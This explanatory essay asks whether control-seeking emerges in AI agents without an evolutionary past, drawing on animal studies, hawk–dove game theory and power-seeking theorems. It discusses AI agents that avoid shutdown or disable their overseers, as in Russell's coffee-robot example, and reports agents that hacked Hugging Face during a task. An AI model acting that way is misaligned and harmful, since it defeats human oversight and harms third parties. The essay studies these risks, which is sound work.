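# Does Dominance-Seeking Emerge Unbidden? Evidence from Artificial Life, Evolved Agents and Multi-Agent Learning

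## The claim that only evolved creatures seek control

Control-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power over resources, territory or other agents. Animals often seek control, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines would too, partly because they disagree about where the behaviour comes from. Some researchers hold that the wish to dominate comes from biological evolution, so a machine with no evolutionary past would lack it unless somebody built it in. Others expect any capable agent to seek control if it stands to gain by doing so.

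Evidence on this claim comes from several fields. Biologists have compared species that differ in how hard they compete for rank. Computer scientists have let programs copy themselves and compete for memory, evolved simulated robots, and trained software agents to gather scarce resources side by side. In some of these experiments nobody told the agents to fight or hoard, so the results are a rough test of whether dominance-seeking emerges unbidden.

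### The argument of Zador and LeCun

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, sets out the view that only evolved creatures seek control. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote it with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. They argue against the fear of accidental takeover, in which machines decide of their own accord to rule. They accept that people could turn AI into weapons and that many workers could lose their jobs to it.

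Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and they argue that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In organisms, natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing, which became instincts in even the simplest nervous systems. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals win rank, and rank helped them reproduce. Zador and LeCun think this history is why humans so easily confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Intelligence by itself, they write, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. On this view, the impulse to dominate grows out of that instinct, so AI lacks both, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

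Zador and LeCun's argument could be used to support two conclusions. The weaker one is that intelligence alone does not imply a wish to dominate, which critics can accept without giving up anything important to their case. The stronger one is that something that did not evolve will not seek control. The argument supports this much less well, because it would also need the premise that only natural selection produces control-seeking. Zador and LeCun show that AI did not acquire a drive for dominance through natural selection, but whether it could acquire one in another way is a separate and mostly empirical question.

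### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun also compare animals, though they present the comparison as speculation. They write that female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans live largely alone and do not seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

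A dominance relationship is a stable pattern between two individuals in which one presses its claim to contested resources and the other yields. A dominance hierarchy is the set of these relationships among all members of a group. Contests settle the relationships, but an animal that expects to lose may then keep its distance, so a settled hierarchy can look peaceful. According to *Rates of agonism among female primates*, biologists expect contests mainly over valuable resources that a few individuals can monopolise. Resource-grabbing means taking or holding resources in a way that leaves less for others, whether or not they have a dominance relationship with the taker.

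The evidence supports the elephant claim fairly well, within its limited scope. *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) reports just 75 interactions in which one female prevailed over another, from a six-year study of 286 known females in a Sri Lankan national park. A dataset on female African savannah elephants in Kenya contained 264, despite fewer hours of close observation and the exclusion of purely submissive gestures, which the Sri Lankan count included. The researchers also tested whether trios of elephants formed consistent hierarchies, in which A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. The Kenyan elephants did so more often than chance would produce, and the Sri Lankan ones did not, although older Asian females had a weak tendency to prevail over younger ones.

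Elephants may, however, settle rank in ways people cannot see. The researcher Chelliah told Mongabay (2016) that two elephants that seem to ignore each other may have communicated through chemical signals, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for humans to hear.

De Silva and colleagues suggest that food and water explain the difference between two such similar animals. The Sri Lankan park gets about 1,510 millimetres of rain a year and the Kenyan reserves about 350. Where food is plentiful, a female who meets a rival can usually eat somewhere else.

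If that is right, female Asian elephants should compete harder when the food is worth competing for, and they do on the Kabini grassland in southern India. Gautam and Vidya (2023) observed them there for *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*. The grassland emerges each dry season as a reservoir recedes, and holds roughly three times as much grass as the nearby forest. Of 92 independent encounters between clans there, 84 involved hostility. In a neighbouring forest, an earlier researcher who followed three radio-collared clans for three years saw only one hostile encounter. Females of the same clan also clashed often on the grassland, at about the rate reported for primates. Yet ranking within clans was weak, and no one has found that higher-ranking females eat better.

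These elephants compete for resources without forming much of a hierarchy, so the lack of a clear hierarchy is a poor guide to how much they compete. The dam that created the reservoir dates from the early 1970s, within the lifetime of an old elephant, which leaves hardly any time for new instincts to evolve. Gautam and Vidya interpret the hostility as a flexible response to a rich patch of food and many competitors.

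The evidence on orangutans is thinner. *The cost of associating with males for Bornean and Sumatran female orangutans* reports that females in company stayed active for longer but spent less time feeding, with only limited signs of any harm from hostile interactions. An animal that loses feeding time whenever it has company probably has little to gain from outranking its neighbours. But the study measured how females spent their time and did not test for rank among them.

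Male Asian elephants compete for mates, and *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* describes how musth, their periodic breeding condition, begins with a surge of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found the difference in its title using ratings of semi-captive elephants. These findings are consistent with the claim but don't test it, because neither study compares testosterone with intelligence as a predictor of dominance-seeking. A difference between the sexes also cannot explain why female savannah elephants form hierarchies and female Asian elephants barely do.

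The larger problem is that all of these animals evolved. They can show that a clever species may get by without strict rank, which supports the modest conclusion, but a comparison of only evolved animals cannot show that evolution is necessary for control-seeking. If anything, the elephants suggest that competition rises and falls with how much there is to win.

### From "no drive" to "no drive by design"

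LeCun has made this argument many times, and his reasons have changed. In January 2024 he told TIME that evolution had hardwired a drive for domination or influence into some humans because humans are a social species organised in hierarchies. He said orangutans lack this drive "because it's completely useless to them". He added that people will set the goals of AI systems, and that giving those systems a goal to dominate would be stupid and would make them impossible to sell.

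In a post quoted by Futurism, LeCun goes further and says that engineers will give AI assistants "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports his proposal for "objective-driven AI", which could act only to serve the objectives people give it, within guardrails. The two guardrails he considers essential are submission to humans and empathy. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his blueprint for an autonomous machine, which includes a module where a designer can hard-wire basic drives. One of his examples is a machine that feels good "when influencing the state of the world to motivate agency". Such a drive would be deliberately designed, rather than evolved or emergent.

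This position differs from the 2019 claim that AI would, by default, have no wish to dominate. It now holds that AI will have no such wish because competent people will prevent it. Both claims could be true, but evidence about what appears in agents when nobody intervenes is relevant only to the 2019 claim.

In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents did not worry him. In one of them, that July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said, and he blamed badly designed test environments. If he is right, agents that were not seeking dominance still broke into another company's systems while carrying out a task, which is close to what his critics predict. Later that month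 in Seoul, he called AI takeover science fiction because present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction*. That argument is about ability, so it would no longer apply if AI became smart enough.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has developed a more careful version of the evolutionary view, partly with his colleague Simon Friederich. Boudry writes for Human Progress that natural selection can act in any medium, and that selfish and aggressive creatures tend to come from *blind* selection, where no one controls which variants reproduce. In domestication, humans choose which variants to copy, based on the traits they want. Breeders made most dogs friendly by refusing to breed from the ones that bit. Boudry argues that AI developers make the same kind of choice when they decide which systems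 to train further and release.

Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal" in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). He describes the goals of evolved creatures as bundles of drives that hold in every context and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, and those of digital systems as narrow targets that depend on context. His favourite illustration, from another essay for Human Progress, is the chess program, which picks moves that lead to checkmate and never resists when someone pulls the plug one move before it wins. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so its failure to resist is no evidence of what it would do with more options.

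Boudry concedes that selection in the wild could create software with drives of its own after millions of rounds of copying, and he would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents for that reason. He therefore claims that only products of blind selection seek control, whatever they are made of, whereas Zador and LeCun's wording suggests that only living things do.

There are two standard replies to this claim. The first is that control is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can seek it without having an instinct for it. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence, and it also has a formal version. In a 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee does better if it disables a person who might switch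 it off. The second reply is that selection can act on software as well as on organisms. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between militaries already exposes AI systems to selection.

LeCun answered Russell that the robot's interest in survival ends once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards. He added that instrumental subgoals, meaning things an agent pursues only as a means, are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked why orangutans don't dominate if subgoals are strong. But LeCun himself says that domination is useless to an orangutan, and nobody expects an agent to pursue something useless as a means, so the example fits both theories equally well. Zador made a more relevant argument, that attacking humans invites retaliation and so will rarely be the best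 plan for a robot that is not all-powerful. This changes the question from whether the robot has an instinct to dominate to whether seizing control would help it achieve its goals.

### How selection and reward shape software

Researchers can test these positions in software because software can acquire behaviour that nobody wrote. One method is the evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding. The experimenter starts with a population of agents, often small neural networks with random settings. Each agent spends some time in a simulated world and earns a score according to a fitness function, such as distance walked or food collected. The algorithm discards low scorers, copies high scorers with small random changes, and runs the next generation. Agents don't have to learn anything during their lives for small advantages to compound. If a variant leaves 1.1 copies for every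 one its rival leaves, after 50 generations it will have grown more than a hundredfold relative to that rival.

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in software or robots. In some artificial-life worlds, the experimenter sets no score. Programs carry instructions for copying themselves and share limited memory or processor time. Copying errors produce variants, and the variants that leave the most surviving copies become common. This is about as close as software comes to the blind selection Boudry has in mind. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm falls between blind selection and domestication, since a human chooses the score but usually does not look at how an agent earns it.

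Reinforcement learning works on the individual agent. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Most methods count future reward as well, at a discount, so that the quantity to maximise is

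$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a good deal for control-seeking. Suppose that seizing a food source costs one point now and brings an extra fifth of a point at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ those later gains are worth 19.8 points, and seizing it is an excellent bargain. With $\gamma = 0.5$ they are worth 0.2 points, and the agent does better to leave the food source alone.

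In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same world. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so the best policy for one keeps changing as the others improve. For example, guarding food may increase an agent's reward while its neighbours retreat, but stop doing so once they learn to fight back.

It matters for Boudry's argument whether an agent was shaped by selection, which changes which agents exist, or by reward, which changes what a given agent does. An agent trained by reward alone has no line of competing ancestors, so if it seeks control, blind selection is not the explanation. Control-seeking among self-copying programs would count against the idea that only living things seek control, but Boudry would expect it.

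### What "unbidden" can mean

The claim that control-seeking emerges unbidden can mean that the designer wrote no rule, reward or score for it. It can also mean something much stronger, that control-seeking appears or carries on where it brings no advantage. Behaviour is advantageous if it raises an agent's reward or its number of copies, whether or not the designer meant it to. A great deal of behaviour that designers never specified is advantageous in this sense.

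In a hypothetical case, an engineer trains two software agents in a simulated orchard and gives each agent one point per apple it picks. The orchard has one tree, which bears ten apples a day. Each agent has time to pick all ten, but if they share the tree, each gets five. The tree stands behind a fence with a single gap. An agent that spends a fifth of its day blocking the gap keeps the other out and picks eight apples. After some training, one of the agents blocks the gap every morning.

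A software agent that did not evolve took control of a resource and shut out a rival, although its engineer wrote no rule about blocking and gave no points for it. Control-seeking therefore cannot be uniquely biological. But the reward for apples explains everything the agent did, since blocking the rival got it eight apples instead of five. Nothing in the result suggests that the agent is disposed to seek control except as a way to get apples.

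Now the engineer plants a second tree, outside the fence, which also bears ten apples. Each agent can pick ten a day without interference, and an agent that blocks the gap loses two apples and gains nothing. If the agent stops blocking once it has had time to adjust, it sought control only as a means. If it keeps giving up two apples a day to keep its neighbour out, it has begun to look like an agent with a drive, which is a disposition to pursue something even when doing so no longer brings a benefit. The human taste for sugar is a familiar example, since it helped our ancestors when sugar was scarce and outlasted the scarcity.

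Even then, the engineer would have to rule out more mundane explanations. A policy that has stopped learning will repeat old movements regardless of the consequences, and an agent that cannot see the second tree has no reason to change. A better test would be to move the gap in the fence. An agent that searches for the new gap to block it is pursuing exclusion, while one that stays in the old spot is only repeating a habit.

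Different findings bear on different versions of the claim. One clear case of software seeking control that nobody specified would refute the view that only living things seek control. Refuting Boudry's version requires a case in agents that blind selection did not produce. To show that a drive for control can arise in software, evolved or otherwise, an experiment must show that agents pursue control even when it puts them at a disadvantage.

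Every such result also depends on what the designer put in. If the designer gave the agents a weapon and points for using it, their violence isn't evidence that violence emerges on its own. If the agents earned points only for food, the designer didn't specify the violence but still made it possible by supplying the weapon. Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Boudry attributes their apparent self-preservation to the continuation of stories that scheming humans might star in. On that account, a machine could acquire an evolved motive by imitating humans.

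Experiments could also support the evolutionary view if capable agents competed for something scarce, could shut others out, would benefit from doing so, had ample time to discover this, and still did not do it. A lack of control-seeking would not support the view if the agents had plenty and left each other alone, like the orangutan, or had no means of taking control, like the chess program.

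## When game theory and decision theory predict control-seeking

What an agent gains by attacking a rival depends on how the rival responds. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) studied this problem in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, which tried to explain why animals of the same species usually fight a "limited war", with few serious injuries. Using game theory and computer simulations, they found that restraint benefits the individual animal as well as the species. A common explanation had been that it evolved for the good of the species. The hawk–dove game comes from this work and is still the simplest model of when seeking control benefits an agent.

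### The hawk–dove game

Two animals meet over a resource worth $V$, and each behaves either as a hawk or as a dove. A hawk attacks and carries on until it gets hurt or its rival backs down. A dove backs down as soon as its rival attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning $V$ or suffering an injury that costs $C$, so each gets $(V-C)/2$ on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, and two doves share equally. If the resource is worth 4 and an injury costs 10, an animal can expect these payoffs:

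| | Rival is a hawk | Rival is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Play hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Play dove** | 0 | 2 |

The best choice depends on the rival. Against a dove it pays to attack, and against a hawk it pays to back down.

Now suppose that many animals meet at random, that they can't recognise each other, and that a share $p$ of them are hawks. On average, a hawk earns

$$-3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 7p$$

and a dove earns

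$$0\cdot p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 2p.$$

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs when the share of hawks, $p$, is 0.4. Below that share, hawks get a higher payoff than doves and leave more offspring, so their share rises; above it, their share falls. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks or, equivalently, at every animal attacking 40 per cent of the time. In general, the stable share is $V/C$, as long as the harm from an injury ($C$) exceeds the value of the resource ($V$).

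Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once everyone has adopted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains why attacking with probability $V/C$ qualifies. A mutant that attacks with some other probability $q$ does as well as an ordinary animal against ordinary opponents, but worse than an ordinary animal against other mutants. With the numbers above, an ordinary animal facing a mutant earns $5(0.4-q)^2$ more than a second mutant would, which is positive for every $q$ except 0.4.

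At the stable mixture, everyone averages 1.2 per meeting, compared with 2 if nobody ever attacked. But a peaceful population isn't stable, because a lone hawk among doves earns 4 per meeting.

The share of hawks moves with the stakes:

| Value of resource | Cost of injury | Stable share of hawks | Share of meetings that become fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
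| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the resource's value, $V$, has the same effect as halving the harm from injury, and once that harm is less than $V$, everyone attacks. Scarcity affects fighting by changing $V$, which is best understood as how much more the winner gets than it would by walking away. An elephant in lush forest can eat elsewhere, so $V$ is small. The Kabini grassland was a rich patch beside a poorer forest, which made $V$ large, and the clans there were hostile. In the Gathering experiment, software agents that learned to collect apples also attacked each other more when apples were scarce.

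### One equation for breeding and learning

The replicator equation describes how a population gets to its stable mixture. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is the average payoff of that strategy and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

A strategy spreads if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. For the share of hawks $x$ in the example, this becomes

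$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-5x),$$

which is positive below 0.4 and negative above it.

Biologists first used the equation to track gene variants and behaviour across generations, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) recounts. But nothing in it refers to genes, offspring or death. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed that it also describes a simple kind of learning, which later researchers call cross-learning. The learner keeps a probability for each action it can take. At each step it does the following:

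1. It picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. It receives a payoff $u$ on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion.

The number $\alpha$ is the step size. If a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ attacks with probability 0.4, and one attack brings the best possible payoff, that probability rises to 0.46.

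It takes only a line of algebra to see the connection. With probability $x_i$ the learner picks action $i$, and $x_i$ then rises by $\alpha f_i(1-x_i)$ on average. With probability $x_j$ it picks some other action $j$, and $x_i$ falls by $\alpha f_j x_i$. Adding these up gives

$$\alpha x_i f_i (1-x_i) - \alpha x_i \sum_{j\neq i} x_j f_j = \alpha\, x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

because $\bar f$ is the sum of all the $x_j f_j$. Apart from the factor $\alpha$, this is the replicator equation. The quantity $x_i$ used to be the share of a population that behaves in a certain way, and now it is how often one agent behaves that way. (The payoffs in the hawk–dove table run from −3 to 4, so they need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, but that only changes the speed.)

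A single learner follows the equation only approximately, because luck also affects what it learns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the theorem that, over any fixed finite period, the match becomes exact as the step size shrinks to zero and time speeds up to compensate.

With larger steps, the correspondence can fail. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared a biological model, a model of imitation and a standard learning algorithm that all have the replicator equation as their limit. In discrete steps, the three could behave very differently, even in games with two players and two actions. Agents may also explore, meaning that they keep trying actions that look worse. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), earlier work on Q-learning, a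 common reinforcement-learning method, found that exploration can change which outcomes are stable. A cross-learner is also far simpler than a neural network that plans over many steps, so the equation can guide what to look for in modern systems but can't guarantee how they will behave.

### Two learners become a hawk and a dove

So far the animals have been anonymous. Suppose instead that just two agents, A and B, meet again and again, and each adapts separately. If A attacks with probability $x$ and B with probability $y$, the equations are

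$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-5y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(2-5x).$$

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) confirms in a lemma that two cross-learners follow equations of this form as their step size shrinks. The only change from the population version is that A's incentive to attack now depends on how often B attacks. In the anonymous population, hawks met each other more often as their numbers rose, which hurt them and kept their numbers in check. In a pair, an agent never meets itself, so becoming more aggressive reduces its rival's incentive to attack but not its own.

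If both attack 40 per cent of the time, neither has a reason to change, but the balance is unstable. Say a run of luck moves A to 0.45 and B to 0.35. Attacking now earns A 0.25 more per meeting than backing down would, and earns B 0.25 less. So A attacks more and B less, which strengthens both incentives. Close to the balance point the gap between them grows exponentially, at a rate of 1.2 times its current size. It stops growing only when A always attacks and B always backs down, with A earning 4 per meeting and B nothing. B is badly off but would lose 3 by fighting back, and A would drop to 2 by sharing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the 40 per cent mixture as the game's only equilibrium, which is true only if both players have to use the same strategy.)

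Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, define a dominance relation as one animal persistently playing hawk and the other persistently playing dove. By this definition, two identical learners in the model that respond only to their own payoffs will form a dominance relationship, and chance decides which one is dominant. The result doesn't depend on cross-learning. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) derives the same kind of paired equations from a different learning rule, provided that the agents don't forget what they have learned. Enough forgetting or random exploration would move both agents back towards attacking about half the time, and neither role would become fixed.

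Real rivals are rarely identical. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) extended the theory to contests in which the rivals differ, for example when one animal has more to gain by winning. Such differences can determine which animal plays hawk, as can facts unrelated to strength, such as which animal arrived first.

In a dominance hierarchy, the relationships between pairs must mostly fit a single ranking. If luck alone settled every pair, a quarter of all trios would form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Circles would be rarer if strength or experience carried over from one rival to the next. In the Chicken Coop experiment, groups of reinforcement-learning agents formed dominance hierarchies.

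A pair of animals also need not end up with a dominant and a subordinate. Grewal and colleagues built a model in which two animals of unequal strength begin by always fighting and use the results to estimate which is stronger. Each then fights less if it expects fighting to leave it worse off, and more otherwise. In one simulation of 200 meetings, the weaker animal gave up and the stronger one stayed aggressive, which fits the common observation that new groups fight a lot and then calm down. When the researchers made fighting more harmful, the two ended up sharing, even though the stronger animal would still have gained from a fight. This is probably because animals that think they are evenly matched expect such harmful fights to leave them worse off, so both back off before they learn that they are unequal.

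The sharing depends on the assumption that an animal that expects to lose by fighting will play dove even against another dove. Grewal and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that animals who meet repeatedly can retaliate. That is reasonable, but the two equations above leave out retaliation, since the learners they describe don't remember individual meetings and can't punish anyone.

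### What this means for "uniquely biological"

Börgers and Sarin described their result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory", which bears directly on Zador and LeCun's argument. If dominance relationships follow from the payoffs and from separate adaptation, it makes no difference whether a lineage adapts over thousands of generations or a single program adapts in an afternoon. The theory therefore doesn't support the idea that only living things seek control. It also goes against Boudry's narrower claim about blind selection, because a cross-learner has no competing ancestors and is not copied. However, these are a model's predictions, and they still need to be tested on agents that weren't built to fit its equations.

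The modeller also gave the agents in the hawk–dove game the ability to attack and a resource that one can keep from the other. Without these, there is nothing to predict. The game predicts that A and B will each do what benefits them most, given what the other is doing. It doesn't predict that either will have a drive for dominance.

An observer could easily mistake a habit for a drive. Suppose that A and B have settled into their roles and the resource then becomes worthless, so that $V = 0$. A no longer gains anything by attacking, but it has no reason to stop, because attacking a rival that always backs down doesn't lower its payoff. Even if each attack did lower A's payoff slightly, A would be slow to stop. The factor $x(1-x)$ makes an agent that attacks 99.9 per cent of the time learn about 250 times more slowly than one that attacks half the time. A could therefore keep threatening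 B over a worthless resource for a very long time because of its learning rule.

### A single agent and its options

The hawk–dove game applies only when an agent has a rival. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns the more general question of whether an agent has reason to seek power whatever its goals are and whoever else is around. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to state this thesis mathematically, and cites LeCun and Zador among those who think the worry about power-seeking may come from treating machines too much like people.

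Their setting is a Markov decision process, which is a world with a set of states where the agent's action and the current state determine what can happen next, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

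Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent starting in state $s$ would collect if it acted optimally for the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't change where it starts. It then averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With ten states, the power is 10/11.

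Suppose a robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it can settle in the kitchen or the library.

```
fork ── left ───> off
     └─ right ──> hallway ──> kitchen
                          └─> library
```

Suppose the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, so the length of the walk doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. In two of them, "off" gets the 3 and the robot should switch itself off. In the other four, it should go right.

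The proof uses the same idea. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" makes going right the best choice. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right, such as those that give the library the 3, have no partner on the left. The more endings there are on the right, the larger the share of reward functions that favour it. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

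The theorems rest on strong assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal. Trained policies rarely are.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, once somebody relabels the states.
- "Most" reward functions means at least half of the versions that come from shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counting equally.
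- The result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward. A related result covers every discount rate but needs symmetries that are harder to satisfy.

More power isn't always worth seeking, so the result is not a tautology. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one road leads to a junction with three destinations and another leads more directly to two of them. The junction offers more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but when rewards are random, the more direct road is the better choice two times out of three.

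### Tarsney and Thorstad

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad have both asked what theorems like these imply about future AI, and they reach rather different conclusions.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, wanted a more general result that doesn't assume rewards add up over time. His agent faces a finite decision tree and maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

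In the simplest case, one situation lets the agent do everything that another would, and more. Whatever its goals, the agent can do at least as well in the first situation, and with some goals it will do strictly better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose it. If the extra possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, as more money or computing power might, practically every agent will choose the situation that gives it more power, and will even sacrifice something or take some risk to get there. Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, the same reasoning applies to survival and free information.

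He then shows the limits of this picture. Most real choices add some options and remove others, and no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof uses an example with four outcomes, in which the more valuable kind of power depends on what the agent wants. One situation lets the agent veto any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it boost any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others should choose the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

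Tarsney thinks the thesis becomes much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve from that position. The thesis may predict little about an agent living among many others of comparable strength.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

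Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

He also challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways, that the agent can never leave. In the robot example, a Dreamland with eight states would hold eight of the ten possible endings, so by the same counting most reward functions would send the robot there. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is unsound because a sensible agent would see that the eight states are much the same, then counting states was never a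 good guide to behaviour. Any answer to this seems to require a claim about which goals agents are likely to have.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. The shuffles matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two options would make him a robber, and adding more possible crimes would produce many more shuffles that make him a criminal, but that doesn't make it likely that he would have become one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some shuffles are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add, however, that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

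Tarsney's simplest results survive both the Dreamland and shuffling objections because they involve no counting. A situation that offers everything another does, and more, is at least as good for *every* goal, including the goals the agent actually has. How often this applies depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If "rich without having robbed anyone" is a different outcome from "rich", then robbing the bank rules out an outcome that staying honest leaves open. Seizing power is therefore a trade-off, like most other choices, for an agent that cares how it gets power, but an agent that doesn't care lacks this reason to hold back.

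The disagreement is mostly about goals. Tarsney asks what follows if we know nothing about them, and says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random. Thorstad thinks we know enough about training to reject that starting point. Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. He told it to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong, and a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it while carrying out a task.

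The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to about whether control-seeking needs an evolutionary past. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, and he would not be surprised if artificial agents tried to improve their position to achieve their goals. He doesn't rob banks because he values other things, and a machine would need to get values like that from somewhere. His argument therefore fits LeCun's later position, that designers will build in restraint, better than the 2019 claim that machines lack the instinct and so have nothing to restrain.

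### Power over the world and dominance over others

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern one agent and its surroundings. A robot can gain power in their sense by charging its battery or keeping a door open, without anyone yielding to it. They write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" power-seeking would tend to disempower other agents. Tarsney gives an example in which it wouldn't. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, but none dominates the others. One person's power limits another's when they want different things and won't defer.

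In the hawk–dove table, an agent can get as much as 4 against a dove but at most 0 against a hawk. Its abilities are the same in both cases, so part of its power over the resource comes from its rival's willingness to back down. An agent that plans ahead could aim for a position where its rival backs down, while a cross-learner may reach one unintentionally.

Suppose that such an agent meets a hawk that will give up after $k$ fights. Backing down brings 0 at every meeting. Holding out costs 3 per fight on average and then brings 4 at every later meeting, which is worth it if

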